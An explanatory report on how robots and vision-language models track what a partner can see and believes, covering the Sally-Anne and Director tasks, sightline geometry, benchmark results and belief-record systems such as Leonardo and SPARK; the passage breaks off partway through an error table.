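# How embodied AI agents model a partner's beliefs and predict what the partner will do

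## The false-belief test and the terms it needs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others, and to use those states to explain or predict their behaviour. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. Roboticists became interested in about 2000, because a machine that works beside people has to anticipate their actions, which depend on their beliefs, including false ones. The best-known test of the ability, the Sally-Anne test, is a short scene acted out with two dolls.

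Sally has a basket and Anne has a box. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child who has watched all this where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally put the marble there and didn't see Anne move it, and people look for things where they believe them to be. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of the place where Sally believes it is. This is an egocentric error, which means treating what one sees or knows oneself as if the other person saw or knew it too.

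The false-belief test requires Sally to be wrong about where the marble is. If Anne had left the marble alone, the child would still say "the basket" and be right, but the experimenter would learn very little from the answer. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task as a test*, explain why with an example. If A knows that the chocolate is in the basket and sees B looking for food, A can expect B to go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without thinking about B's mind. If B falsely believes that the chocolate is in another container, A can predict correctly only by considering that belief or by luck.

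Psychologists also run a control version, in which the protagonist watches the move and so ends up with a true belief. Three-year-olds typically pass the control and fail the false-belief version, as Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) report. A child who always named the object's real location would produce this pattern. The control also helps detect the opposite shortcut, which matters more for machines. A program that always named the place where Sally left the marble would pass every false-belief trial without tracking what she saw, but it would fail when Sally could see Anne move the marble. Researchers have since built such variants in simulation by moving Sally around the room. Passing the false-belief version therefore rules out the first shortcut but not the second.

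### Where the test comes from

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because assuming them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four half-minute videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas that, for instance, hung overhead or lay outside the bars. Then they offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, where guessing would have given about 12. All three mistakes came on one problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box.

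Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah believed that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that this experiment could not settle the matter. Sarah might have completed a familiar sequence of events, or picked what she herself would do in the actor's place. A more serious problem was that the actor's beliefs in the videotapes always matched the facts.

Two philosophers quickly proposed a remedy, which was to change the situation without the actor's knowledge. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested letting the chimpanzee see someone turn a key while the actor looks away, or take away a box that a screen hides from the actor. Daniel Dennett's example was a puppet show. As Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) recount it, Punch tosses about a box that he thinks contains Judy, and the children, who know it doesn't, squeal with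 delight at what he is about to discover. Dennett wanted a natural test of this kind, ideally one without words, but developmental psychologists turned the idea into an interview.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first version of the false-belief test in 1983. Children aged three to nine saw a protagonist put an object in one place, then saw it moved to a second place while he was away. According to the abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three-to-four-year-olds, 57% of the four-to-six-year-olds and 86% of the six-to-nine-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two stories. Poor memory does not account for the errors, because the four-to-six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases.

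In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story to use it with autistic children, and told it with dolls named Sally and Anne. Twenty-three of 27 children without a diagnosis and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome answered correctly, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did.

Children may fail the false-belief test for reasons other than an inability to reason about beliefs. Bloom and German point out that the child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a task that doesn't involve beliefs, in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief test, so their difficulty does seem to lie with belief. Ordinary three-year-olds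 fail both, so their results don't support the same conclusion. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) take studies of where infants look, and for how long, to suggest that the ability could be present well before children can answer the question at about four.

Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded from thirty years of experiments that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. An eye-tracking study by Krupenye and colleagues (2016) later suggested that great apes do anticipate where a mistaken individual will search.

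### Belief states and how they go out of date

In the play, the child is the *observer*, who models the mind of Sally, the *partner*. A *belief state* is everything an agent takes to be true of the world, such as which objects are where. A *false belief* is a belief that does not match the world, typically because something changed while the believer was not looking. False beliefs can arise only under *partial observability*, the condition in which no agent sees the whole state of the world, as in nearly every room with furniture and a door. An *embodied agent* is a robot, or a character in a simulated world, that perceives from a position in space and acts there.

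Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi (2025), in *BeliefNest*, a simulator for such agents inside the video game Minecraft, write the mechanism down in two lines. Let $s$ be the true state of the world. Agent $i$ receives an observation, which is the part of $s$ that is visible from where $i$ stands, and then revises its belief state $b_i$:

$$o_i = O_i(s), \qquad b_i \leftarrow \mathrm{update}(b_i, o_i)$$

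The update overwrites the entries for whatever $i$ can see and leaves the rest unchanged. When Anne moves the marble, $s$ changes, but Sally is out on her walk and her observation includes neither the basket nor the box. Her entry for the marble therefore stays at "basket", which was true before the move and is now false.

The rule is a simplification that leaves out forgetting and inference. If Sally knew that Anne was a thief, she might well infer that Anne had moved the object and look in the box first.

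### Beliefs about beliefs

Now suppose that Sally peeks back through the window on her way out and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her. Sally thinks that the marble is in the box. This is a true *first-order* belief, a belief about the world. Anne thinks that Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket. This is a false *second-order* belief, a belief about someone's first-order belief. Sally knows that Anne did not see her, so she thinks that Anne thinks that Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket. This is a true *third-order* belief. The series has no logical end, but Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four such steps make people uncomfortable.

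Researchers number these layers differently, so the same number can mean different things in different papers. They disagree about whether to count the observer. Sagara and colleagues treat the observer as a character in the simulated world with its own beliefs, so what they call Sally's first-order belief becomes a second-order belief from the observer's perspective. In *EnactToM*, a benchmark of 300 household tasks for teams of simulated agents, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) model knowledge instead of belief. They write $K_a(\varphi)$ for "agent $a$ knows the fact $\varphi$", which holds once $a$ has observed the fact or received it in a message. In their text, $d$ nested operators require reasoning of order $d-1$, so $K_a(K_b(\varphi))$ is first-order, but their table of orders gives the same formula the number 2.

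| What the observer has in mind | Counted from the partner | BeliefNest | EnactToM, text | EnactToM, table of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The marble is in the box | no order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sally thinks the marble is in the basket | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The rest of this report counts orders of belief from the partner, leaving out the observer's own layer. This is the usual practice in psychology and the easiest to keep straight. Sally's belief about the marble is then first-order, no matter who is thinking about it.

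### From position to action

To predict what Sally will do, an observer must work out, in order, where she was, what she saw from there, what she therefore believes, and how she will act on that belief.

Sally's position, the direction she faces and any obstacles determine her perceptual access, meaning what she can see or hear. Psychologists distinguish working out whether she can see the box (level-1 perspective-taking) from working out how it looks from her side (level-2). The third step depends on everything she has seen so far, because a single glance at the right moment is enough to correct a false belief. The last step depends on what she wants as well as what she believes. If Sally has come back for her coat, her belief about the marble doesn't help predict what she will do. Premack and Woodruff had hoped to study an animal's grasp of purposes separately from its grasp of knowledge.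 Bennett objected that we can infer what someone thinks from her actions only by assuming something about what she wants, and can infer what she wants only by assuming something about what she thinks.

An error at one step in this chain carries into later steps. If an observer places Sally half a metre too far to the left, it may wrongly conclude that she can see the box, and its prediction will then be wrong even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

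When a child hears the story, the narrator says that Sally has left, so the child can assume that Sally didn't see the marble being moved. A written version gives large language models the same help, and the leading ones now pass routinely, although critics such as Damian Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that associative learning from training data could explain this. An embodied agent in the room has no narrator, so it has to work out from its own cameras where Sally is and what blocks her view. Its own view is also partial, so it can be wrong about where the marble is as well as about what Sally saw. If it loses sight of her, for example, it may conclude that she missed the move when she actually watched it from around a corner.

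In 1978 Bennett proposed tests in which the chimpanzee's own best move depends on what the other party is about to do, so that she would show her prediction by acting on it. He distrusted the test in which Sarah chose photographs, because nobody could be sure what she took her task to be. Daniela O'Neill's 1996 experiment with two-year-olds, which Bloom and German describe, comes close to what he proposed. Each child saw an attractive toy put on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture to its place if the parent had been absent. These children were about two years too young for the Sally-Anne question. The parent's ignorance is surely easier to keep track of than a false belief, but the children did adjust what they said and did to what someone else had seen.

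Juneja and colleagues point to the same contrast when they criticize text-based tests, in which the agent only answers questions and never takes part. In their simplest example, agent A puts a bowl on a table and agent B has to confirm that it is there. B can confirm only what it has seen or been told, so A has to notice what B doesn't know and make sure B finds out.

An observer who is in the scene can also ask Sally what she thinks, or correct her false belief by telling her where the marble is. In the classic test, the child only watches. Jung (2026) argues in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* that roboticists took from this test the assumption that understanding people means inferring their hidden states from outside, when much of that understanding happens during the interaction.

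Jung dates that inheritance to a 2002 journal article by Brian Scassellati, the first systematic attempt to bring models of child development into robotics. An earlier conference version, *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, uses Leslie's and Baron-Cohen's accounts of how children acquire theory of mind as plans for Cog, an upper-body humanoid at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scassellati started with the perceptual skills of telling animate from inanimate motion and finding the direction of a person's gaze. Cog was still far from being able to attribute a false belief to anyone.

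## Working out what another agent can see

A robot that can find the direction of a person's gaze, as Scassellati wanted Cog to do, still has to work out what the person can see. Psychologists, following John Flavell, call this level-1 perspective-taking. Level 2 covers how a thing looks from the person's position and where it lies relative to them. Suppose two people face each other with a large numeral on the floor between them, and one of them sees a 6. That person needs only level 1 to tell that the other can see the numeral, but needs level 2 to tell that the other sees a 9.

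*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to spatial relations. Judging whether a jar is in front of someone or behind them is a level-1 task, because the direction they face determines the answer. Left and right require level-2 perspective taking, because they are reversed for an observer facing that person.

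People find level 2 harder than level 1. For a level-1 judgement, they only have to follow a line from the other person's eyes to the object, and adults do this quickly and often spontaneously. At level 2, they have to mentally rotate the scene to the other person's viewpoint while suppressing their own view, which would give a different answer. Adults take longer the further the other person's viewpoint is turned from their own, and children master level 2 later than level 1.

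### The sightline computation

A program can answer the level-1 question from a floor plan. It needs the partner's position $p$, the direction $f$ in which the partner faces (a vector of length 1), the angle $\alpha$ of the partner's field of view, and the position $q$ of each object. An object lies within the field of view if its direction from the partner differs from the facing direction by at most half of $\alpha$:

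$$\frac{f\cdot(q-p)}{|q-p|}\ \ge\ \cos\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

If the object passes this check, the program draws a ray from $p$ to $q$. The partner can see the object if nothing opaque crosses the ray.

For example, a partner at (0, 0) faces along the positive $x$-axis with a 120-degree field of view, 60 degrees to either side. A wall runs from (2, 1) to (2, 3).

| Object | Angle from facing direction | Where the ray crosses the line $x=2$ | Result |
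|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 14° | (2, 0.5), past the end of the wall | seen |
| (4, 3) | 37° | (2, 1.5), inside the wall | hidden |
| (−1, 2) | 117° | no ray needed | outside the field of view |

Telling left from right takes one more calculation. If $q-p=(d_x,d_y)$, the object is on the partner's left when $f_x d_y - f_y d_x$ is positive and on the right when negative. For the object at (4, 1) the value is 1, so it is on the partner's left. For an observer at (8, 0) who faces the partner, the value is −1, so the same object is on the observer's right. Level 2 is therefore hardly more difficult than level 1 for a program that has coordinates for everything. People and vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, have to start from a single view of the scene instead.

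A robot also has to estimate the coordinates, and an error can change which objects it thinks the partner can see. If the partner actually stands at (0, 1.2), the wall hides the object at (4, 1). If the partner stands at (0, −1.2), the object at (4, 3) comes into view. The width of the field of view is also an assumption. Prunty and colleagues use a cone of 60 degrees, which would exclude the object at (4, 3) even without the wall. Real objects also have size, so a wall may hide half of a box. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by discarding any scene with a partly hidden block, but a robot in a kitchen can't do that.

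### Adults in the Director Task

Adults can know what a partner sees and still fail to use that knowledge. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) showed this in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, using what researchers now call the Director Task. A participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of an upright 4 × 4 grid of slots that held everyday objects. The director, a research assistant posing as another participant, told the participant how to move the objects. Some slots had a backing that hid their contents from the director. In one arrangement, the participant could see three candles, the smallest of them in a slot hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two he could see.

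The twenty participants had ample opportunity to understand this, including a practice trial in which they swapped roles with the director. Yet they reached for the hidden object in 23% of the critical trials and moved it in 17%. This is the same egocentric error, here made by adults. When the hidden slot held something that did not fit the instruction, such as a toy monkey, nobody reached for it. Even participants who chose correctly were slower when a hidden object also fitted the description, with the median time before they settled on the right object rising from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds.

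In a second experiment, forty other participants put the objects into the hidden slots themselves and still reached for them in 20% of trials, which makes it less likely that the first group had simply lost track of which slots were hidden. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, had participants hide an object in a bag, so they knew that the director did not know what it was. They tried to move the hidden object in 30% of cases, and 71% of participants did so at least once in four opportunities.

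Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, argue that the script misled people. In one item the director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette, while a roll of tape lay in a hidden slot. A considerate speaker who knows that some objects are hidden would say "the cassette tape", so a listener who expects such care may reasonably take "the tape" to mean the roll. Hawkins and Goodman ran the game online, first with the scripted instructions and then with speakers who chose their own words. Listeners made errors on 43% of critical trials with the script and 24% when speakers chose their own words. The second figure drops to 10% if the two most confusing pairs of objects are excluded.

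So the script explains much of the effect, but some of it remains when people talk normally. Guo and colleagues also note that adults make fewer errors when they follow an arbitrary rule that excludes the same objects than when they follow a director. This suggests that using someone else's view is harder than just ignoring a few slots.

### Vision-language models at other viewpoints

Prunty and colleagues gave versions of both kinds of task to four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o4-mini. The last two write out reasoning before they answer. Newer models have superseded all four, but no other study here reports accuracy by viewpoint in as much detail.

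In Prunty and colleagues' Rotating Figure Task, each image shows a person in a room from above, with a character such as a 6 or a 9 on the floor. The person may face any direction, so the angle between their viewpoint and the model's ranges from 0 degrees (the same view) to 180 (opposite sides). The researchers generated 15,000 images and asked 27,000 questions about them. In pilot runs, the models had trouble telling which way the person faced, so the researchers drew an arrow on the person. Even with the arrow, the best model correctly named the side of the image the person faced in only 75% of cases, or 84% when the person was not facing a corner.

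The table gives the percentage of correct answers to three of the questions. The "Sees it" question is whether the person can see the character (level 1). The "Looks like" question is which character the person sees (level 2). In "Both", there is one character on each side of the person, and the question is which one the person sees on their left, or on their right.

| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
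|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees it | GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 60 | 68 | 74 |
| | GPT-4o | 70 | 67 | 74 | 78 |
| | o4-mini | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| | o3 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| Looks like | GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| | GPT-4o | 31 | 28 | 34 | 54 |
| | o4-mini | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| | o3 | 60 | 37 | 33 | 72 |
| Both | GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| | GPT-4o | 75 | 42 | 17 | 2 |
| | o4-mini | 80 | 47 | 25 | 28 |
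| | o3 | 77 | 52 | 27 | 31 |

GPT-4o-mini's fall from 82% to 7% is what we would expect if the model reports the character as it appears in the image, which is right when the two views coincide but wrong when they are opposite. On the "looks like" question, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini instead do best near 0 and 180 degrees and worst in between, whereas adults stay accurate at every angle but slow down as the angle grows. Prunty and colleagues suspect that the models use a mirroring shortcut when the person is opposite, such as swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9. This shortcut requires no rotation, but it doesn't help at 90 degrees.

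The dip may also have occurred because the character lies sideways in the image at intermediate angles and the models misread it. The control questions tested only upright characters, so they don't rule this out. But o4-mini showed a similar dip when asked whether the character was on the person's left or right, which requires no reading. Its accuracy fell from 86% at small angles to about 65% in the middle, then rose to 80%. The mirroring explanation therefore looks plausible for the dip, but on the combined question even the reasoning models ended near the 25% that guessing would give.

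*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested level 2 on 103 publicly available models, mostly older ones. Each picture shows a card with characters on it, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the far side. The model picks the monkey's view from four options. The average score was 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because 76% of all answers repeated what the camera saw. Twenty-four of the models also took two control tests, which showed that most could tell the monkey's view differed from the camera's but could not produce it. They recognized the difference in 90% of cases, but scored 26%, about chance, when they had to rotate the characters with no monkey involved.

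The answer key is questionable, though. Wang and colleagues describe an upright card with the monkey behind it, but they count the string rotated 180 degrees as correct. The monkey would see that if the card lay flat between it and the camera. From behind an upright card, it would see blank paper, or mirror writing if light shone through. One model answered that a "q" would look like a "p" from the other side, which is true of mirror writing, but it was marked wrong. Repeating the camera's view is wrong on any of these readings, so the evidence of egocentric bias is more reliable than the accuracy scores.

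For their Director Task, Prunty and colleagues generated 8,000 grids and presented each as an image and as text. They class the trials with hidden objects as level 2, because the listener has to suppress its own view. By the definition above, though, whether the director can see an object is a level-1 question, and the hard part is using the answer. The text version marks every hidden cell "BLOCKED", so the model doesn't have to work out sightlines, but accuracy still fell from 95% to 42% when a hidden object also fitted the description. With images it fell from 74% to 29%. The best model, o3, dropped from 98% to 59% across both versions combined.

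Three of the models also had trouble with instructions such as "the leftmost, from my point of view", but o3 stayed above 96% as long as no hidden object also fit the description. The director always stands directly opposite, so a model only has to swap left and right.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Their scenes show coloured blocks on a table, with a partition that hides one block from a director on the far side. The models were right 71% of the time about which blocks the director could see. When the director asked them to move, say, the largest block, they chose correctly 12% of the time and took the hidden block 78% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose correctly in all twelve scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one,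 and the other seven models in none.

Zhang and colleagues tested only twelve scenes, but they ran useful controls on seven of the models. When they removed the partition, or moved the director to the model's own side of the table, all seven models picked the right block in at least eleven scenes, so they could see the blocks and compare sizes. After the move, the partition hid nothing from the director, yet Claude Opus 4.7 listed the visible blocks correctly in only seven scenes, compared with all twelve when there was no partition. The model may have assumed that the partition blocked the director's view without checking whether it did.

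Scores vary just as widely among more recent models. In Guo and colleagues' scenes, GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies, while GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model of the same generation, chose it in 78% of its replies.

### Mirrors, glances, sounds and inattention

Even a perfect sightline computation gets some ordinary situations wrong, such as those involving mirrors. In the earlier example, if a mirror hangs along the line $y=-1$ from $x=0$ to $x=2$, the partner at (0, 0) can see the object at (4, 3), although the wall blocks the direct ray. To detect this, the program has to find the object's reflected image, at (4, −5), and draw a ray to it from the partner. That ray is 51 degrees from the facing direction and meets the mirror at (0.8, −1). From there the path to the real object crosses $x=2$ at a height of 0.5, just past the end of the wall. People make mistakes about mirrors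 too, often assuming that someone looking towards a mirror sees their own face even when the layout makes that impossible.

A glance is easier to compute, but an observer can miss it more easily. The partner needs only a moment to turn 57 degrees to the left and bring the object at (−1, 2) into view. An observer looking elsewhere at that moment will keep assuming that the partner doesn't know about the object.

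The wall doesn't block sound. If someone drops a jar at (4, 3), the partner hears that something has broken, and roughly where, but may not know what it was. An observer that tracks only what the partner sees will assume that the partner's beliefs haven't changed. If the observer treats hearing as another kind of seeing, it will assume the partner knows that a jar broke.

Suppose someone moves a cup away from (4, 1) while the partner is facing it but reading a message on a phone. The ray is clear, so the computation returns "seen", and the update rule of Sagara and colleagues changes the belief attributed to the partner. But the partner may well not have noticed the move. Noticing takes attention as well as perceptual access, and the floor plan doesn't show attention. An eye tracker would help, since a person who never looked up from the phone probably missed the move, but people can look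 straight at something without registering it.

If a robot assistant wrongly assumes that its partner saw the cup being moved, it says nothing and lets them reach for a cup that is no longer there. If it makes the opposite mistake, it just tells them something they already know.

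## Keeping a separate record of what a person believes

A sightline computation gives what a partner can see at one moment, but the partner's beliefs depend on everything they have seen so far. The simplest way for a robot to track those beliefs is to store two lists of object locations, one for itself and one for the partner. The partner's list is a *belief record*, and a robot with several partners keeps one for each. When the robot perceives an event, it updates its own list, and it updates a partner's list only if that partner could perceive the event too.

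Under the update rule of Sagara and colleagues, an agent overwrites its entries for whatever it sees and keeps the rest. Their simulator can read the true state of the world, $s$, but a robot has only its own record, $b_R$, so it must use that to work out what partner $P$ sees:

$$b_R \leftarrow \mathrm{update}(b_R,\ O_R(s)), \qquad b_P \leftarrow \mathrm{update}(b_P,\ O_P(b_R))$$

Here $O_R(s)$ is what the robot perceives, and $O_P(b_R)$ is the part of the robot's own record that falls within the partner's view. If a robot watches the Sally-Anne scene, its entries for the marble develop like this:

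| Event | Robot's own record | Record for Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the marble to the box | box | basket |
| Sally comes back and finds both lids shut | box | basket |
| Sally opens the basket | box | unknown |

Sally's false belief appears in the second row without any special step in the program. The robot predicts where she will look by reading her entry instead of its own.

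The last row requires slightly more than overwriting. When Sally looks into the empty basket, she doesn't see the marble, so a program that records only the objects a person sees would still record her as believing the marble is there. *Users’ Belief Awareness in Reinforcement Learning-based Situated Human-Robot Dialogue Management* (Ferreira, Milliez and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how to handle this. Once a person sees that a red book is no longer on the bedside table, the robot changes the book's position in her record to "unknown". The robot also updates her record when it tells her where the book is.

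Marking each object in the robot's own list as visible or not visible to Sally would be simpler than keeping a second list, but it would not record where she last saw the marble. When she returned to the closed containers, the list would place the marble in the box and mark it "not visible". Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, rejected such a tag for a similar reason and gave their robot a complete second set of beliefs.

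### Leonardo and the locked boxes

Leonardo, a robot at the MIT Media Lab, runs software that groups raw observations, such as a button and a light at the same spot, into objects and merges them with the objects it has already stored. To model a person, Leonardo runs a second copy of this software. The copy receives only observations of things the person can see, converted to the person's coordinates. The design follows simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by running their own mental processes from the other person's position.

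Leonardo also uses its record of a person's beliefs to infer what they want. Suppose someone reaches for the lock on box A, and Leonardo's record of their beliefs has cookies in that box. Leonardo concludes that they want cookies. It then plans how to help using the record of its own beliefs, in which the cookies are in box B.

Breazeal and colleagues tested this with an actor who tried to open a locked box. First, 20 people took Leonardo's part. Each had a packet of cookies and a bag of chips and could give the actor one of them, but was not allowed to speak. Every task began with the actor watching an experimenter put cookies in box A and chips in box B.

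In task 1, the actor tries to open box B. In task 2, the experimenter swaps the contents while the actor is out of the room, and the actor returns and tries box A. Task 3 adds a box C, which holds the key to box B. After an unseen swap, the actor tries to open C, so the helper has to infer that the actor wants chips. Task 4 has two actors, only one of whom sees the swap, and both later try box A. The actor who missed the swap (4a) wants cookies, and the one who saw it (4b) wants chips.

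| Task | Actor's belief | Gave the right item | Gave the wrong item | Gestured, helped otherwise or did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | false | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | false | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 4a | false | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| 4b | true | 13 | 4 | 3 |

A helper can't pass Task 4 by using either of the shortcuts that can pass a version of the Sally-Anne test. Relying on what box A now contains would lead the helper to wrongly give the first actor chips, and relying on the original arrangement would lead it to wrongly give the second actor cookies.

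Leonardo wasn't dexterous enough to hand anything over, so it used a remote control to open one of two small boxes beside the actor. It opened the right one in every task. Without the remote control, it pointed to the right box or key when the actor was mistaken, and did nothing when the actor was already at the right box.

Breazeal and colleagues had expected people to outperform Leonardo, but several participants found it hard to remember where things were and who believed what. The comparison favours the robot because its software had no trouble remembering, and ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the actors and objects with millimetre accuracy. Breazeal and colleagues list only one outcome for Leonardo in each task and condition, so there is no error rate to compare with the human figures. They demonstrated that the record leads the robot to give the right help when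 its perception is almost perfect.

A further experiment tested a simulated Leonardo with and without a separate record of the teacher's beliefs. The teacher put pegs into the holes of all the blocks on a table except a blue one, which a barrier hid from the teacher but not from the learner. With the record, Leonardo learned the rule "fill all the holes". Without it, Leonardo learned "fill all but the blue one". People differed in a similar way. Of 20 who watched a live teacher, six adopted a rule that took the teacher's view into account and one adopted a rule that ignored it. Of 21 who saw only pictures of the result, one took the teacher's view into account and twelve ignored it. Most people who watched the live teacher came up with some other rule, however, so the rule Leonardo learned with the record matched the most common answer in that group, but not a majority.

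### Beliefs in a spatial model

In *A framework for endowing an interactive robot with reasoning capabilities about perspective-taking* (2014), Milliez, Warnier and colleagues gave a robot in Toulouse a similar ability using a program called SPARK ("spatial reasoning and knowledge"), and the robot passed the Sally-Anne test. According to Ferreira and colleagues, SPARK loads the walls and furniture in advance, finds movable objects with stereo cameras and locates people with a posture sensor such as a Kinect. It uses the resulting 3D model to compute what each person can see and reach, and counts anything within a metre as reachable. SPARK keeps a separate model of the world for each person, which is internally consistent but can differ from the robot's.

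When an object drops out of the robot's sight, SPARK checks whether something is blocking the view. If so, it keeps the object's last known position in the robot's own record. If not, it removes the object from that record. Dissing and Bolander (2020) point out in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that SPARK, like Leonardo, handles only first-order beliefs.

Ferreira and colleagues tried to measure how much such records help the user. Six people asked a simulated robot to fetch and move objects, and in 30% of the 240 dialogues they started with a false belief about where an object was. For a robot that followed handwritten dialogue rules, using the person's record raised the success rate on these tasks from 72% to 83%. A robot that had learned its dialogue strategy succeeded in 83% of them with or without the record, but needed about one fewer turn with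 it. The confidence intervals are around 20 percentage points, so neither difference is reliable. The researchers also gave users the false belief in their instructions, so the trial tested how the robot used a person's record, not whether it could build one by watching.

### What people in a game remembered

Breazeal's and Milliez's systems both assume that people take in whatever is in view. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) tested this kind of record against people's own answers. Thirty participants cooked soup with a robot in an online game, seeing only a half-circle of the kitchen in front of them. Every 30 seconds the game paused for two multiple-choice questions, such as where the closest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. Kolb and Feigh then replayed the games to build a record of each player's beliefs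 and used it to predict that player's answers.

Even when the robot could see the entire kitchen, its predictions scored only between 55% and 75% on average, with half a point for near misses. The players' answers matched the actual state of the kitchen about equally well, so a robot that assumed every player knew that state would have predicted the answers about as accurately. Kolb and Feigh explain this by saying that players soon saw any change that mattered to the questions but did not always remember it. Some may also have misunderstood what they saw. A program that computes only what players can see does not account for either kind of error.

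Narrowing the robot's own view did not significantly change the scores, but it did cause one mistake. A player put a plate down on a counter where the robot couldn't see it. The robot's record still had the plate in the player's hands, and so did the record it kept for the player, who knew where the plate was. This happened because, under the formula above, the robot fills the partner's record from its own. It can therefore represent a partner who has missed something, but not one who has seen something the robot missed.

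### A robot that follows someone through a house

In *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020), Yuan, Liu and colleagues criticized earlier belief records as too brittle for noisy camera images because they depend on handmade symbols. Their system looks for the most probable combination of object positions and beliefs, given video from several cameras. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), Kolb, Garg and colleagues returned to the simple record but built it from one moving robot's colour and depth camera.

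The robot starts with a map of the house that lists every object, and copies it into two records, one for itself and one for the person. Each entry consists of a class, such as "cup", and a position. To update its own record, the robot finds objects with OWLv2, a detector that accepts any description in words, and outlines them with the model SAM2. It then uses its depth camera to get their positions.

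When a person comes into view, the robot estimates their skeleton and uses the hips and shoulders to estimate which way they are facing, because head direction is unreliable from across a room. It then works out which objects in its own record the person can see, counting only walls as obstacles. If the robot has lost sight of the person for a while, it uses A*, a standard search for short paths, to guess their route and adds everything they would have seen along the way.

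These choices cause predictable errors. A person who glances over their shoulder sees things outside the field of view that the robot estimates from their torso direction. When the robot guesses the person's route, it works out what they saw from where objects are now, not where they were when the person walked past. If someone moved a cup after the person left the kitchen, the robot may conclude that the person saw it in its new place, and so fail to record their false belief about where it is. Kolb and colleagues leave the use of past positions to future work.

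The robot must also decide which stored object a new sighting belongs to. It pairs sightings with entries of the same class so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Suppose the record of the person's beliefs has cups at (0, 0) and (4, 0), in metres, and the person now sees a cup at (4, 3). The nearest entry is the one at (4, 0), 3 metres away, so the robot moves that entry to (4, 3). If someone had actually carried the other cup there, the record would still include a cup at (0, 0), where there is none, and would no longer include the one at (4, 0).

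Kolb and colleagues measure the difference between two belief states $A$ and $B$ with a quantity they call SMCC, for "summed minimum cost by class". For every class $c$, they look for the pairing $\pi$ of the objects in $A$ with those in $B$ that gives the smallest total distance, and then add up these distances:

$$\mathrm{SMCC}(A,B)=\sum_{c}\ \min_{\pi}\sum_{a\in A_c}|a-\pi(a)|$$

If a person believes that two cups are at (0, 0) and (4, 0) when they are really at (0, 0) and (4, 3), the best pairing of believed and actual positions gives a total distance of 0 + 3 = 3 metres, or 1.5 metres per object. The crossed pairing gives 9 metres. If two cups trade places, the SMCC stays at zero because the measure treats objects of the same class as interchangeable. The robot would need a separate class for each cup to detect that someone has mistaken another person's cup for their own.

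The main test, "Parents are Out!", takes place in VirtualHome, a household simulator. A person leaves a tidy house, and most objects change places while they are away. The person then walks through all the rooms with the robot following, which takes about a minute. The robot's estimates of where the person thought objects were had an average error of about 0.36 metres per object, substantially smaller than the person's own error about where the objects actually were. Kolb and colleagues attribute more than a third of the robot's error to the simulator, which does not report exactly where its cameras point.

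An average like this can hide large mistakes. If the entries for nine of ten objects are correct and the tenth is 3.6 metres off, the average is also 0.36 metres, and the tenth object may be the one the person is about to look for.

To find the source of the error, the researchers replaced parts of the system with perfect information from the simulator:

| Objects | Person's pose | Person's path when out of sight | Mean error (m) |
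|---|---|---|---|
| detected | estimated | A* | 0.356 |
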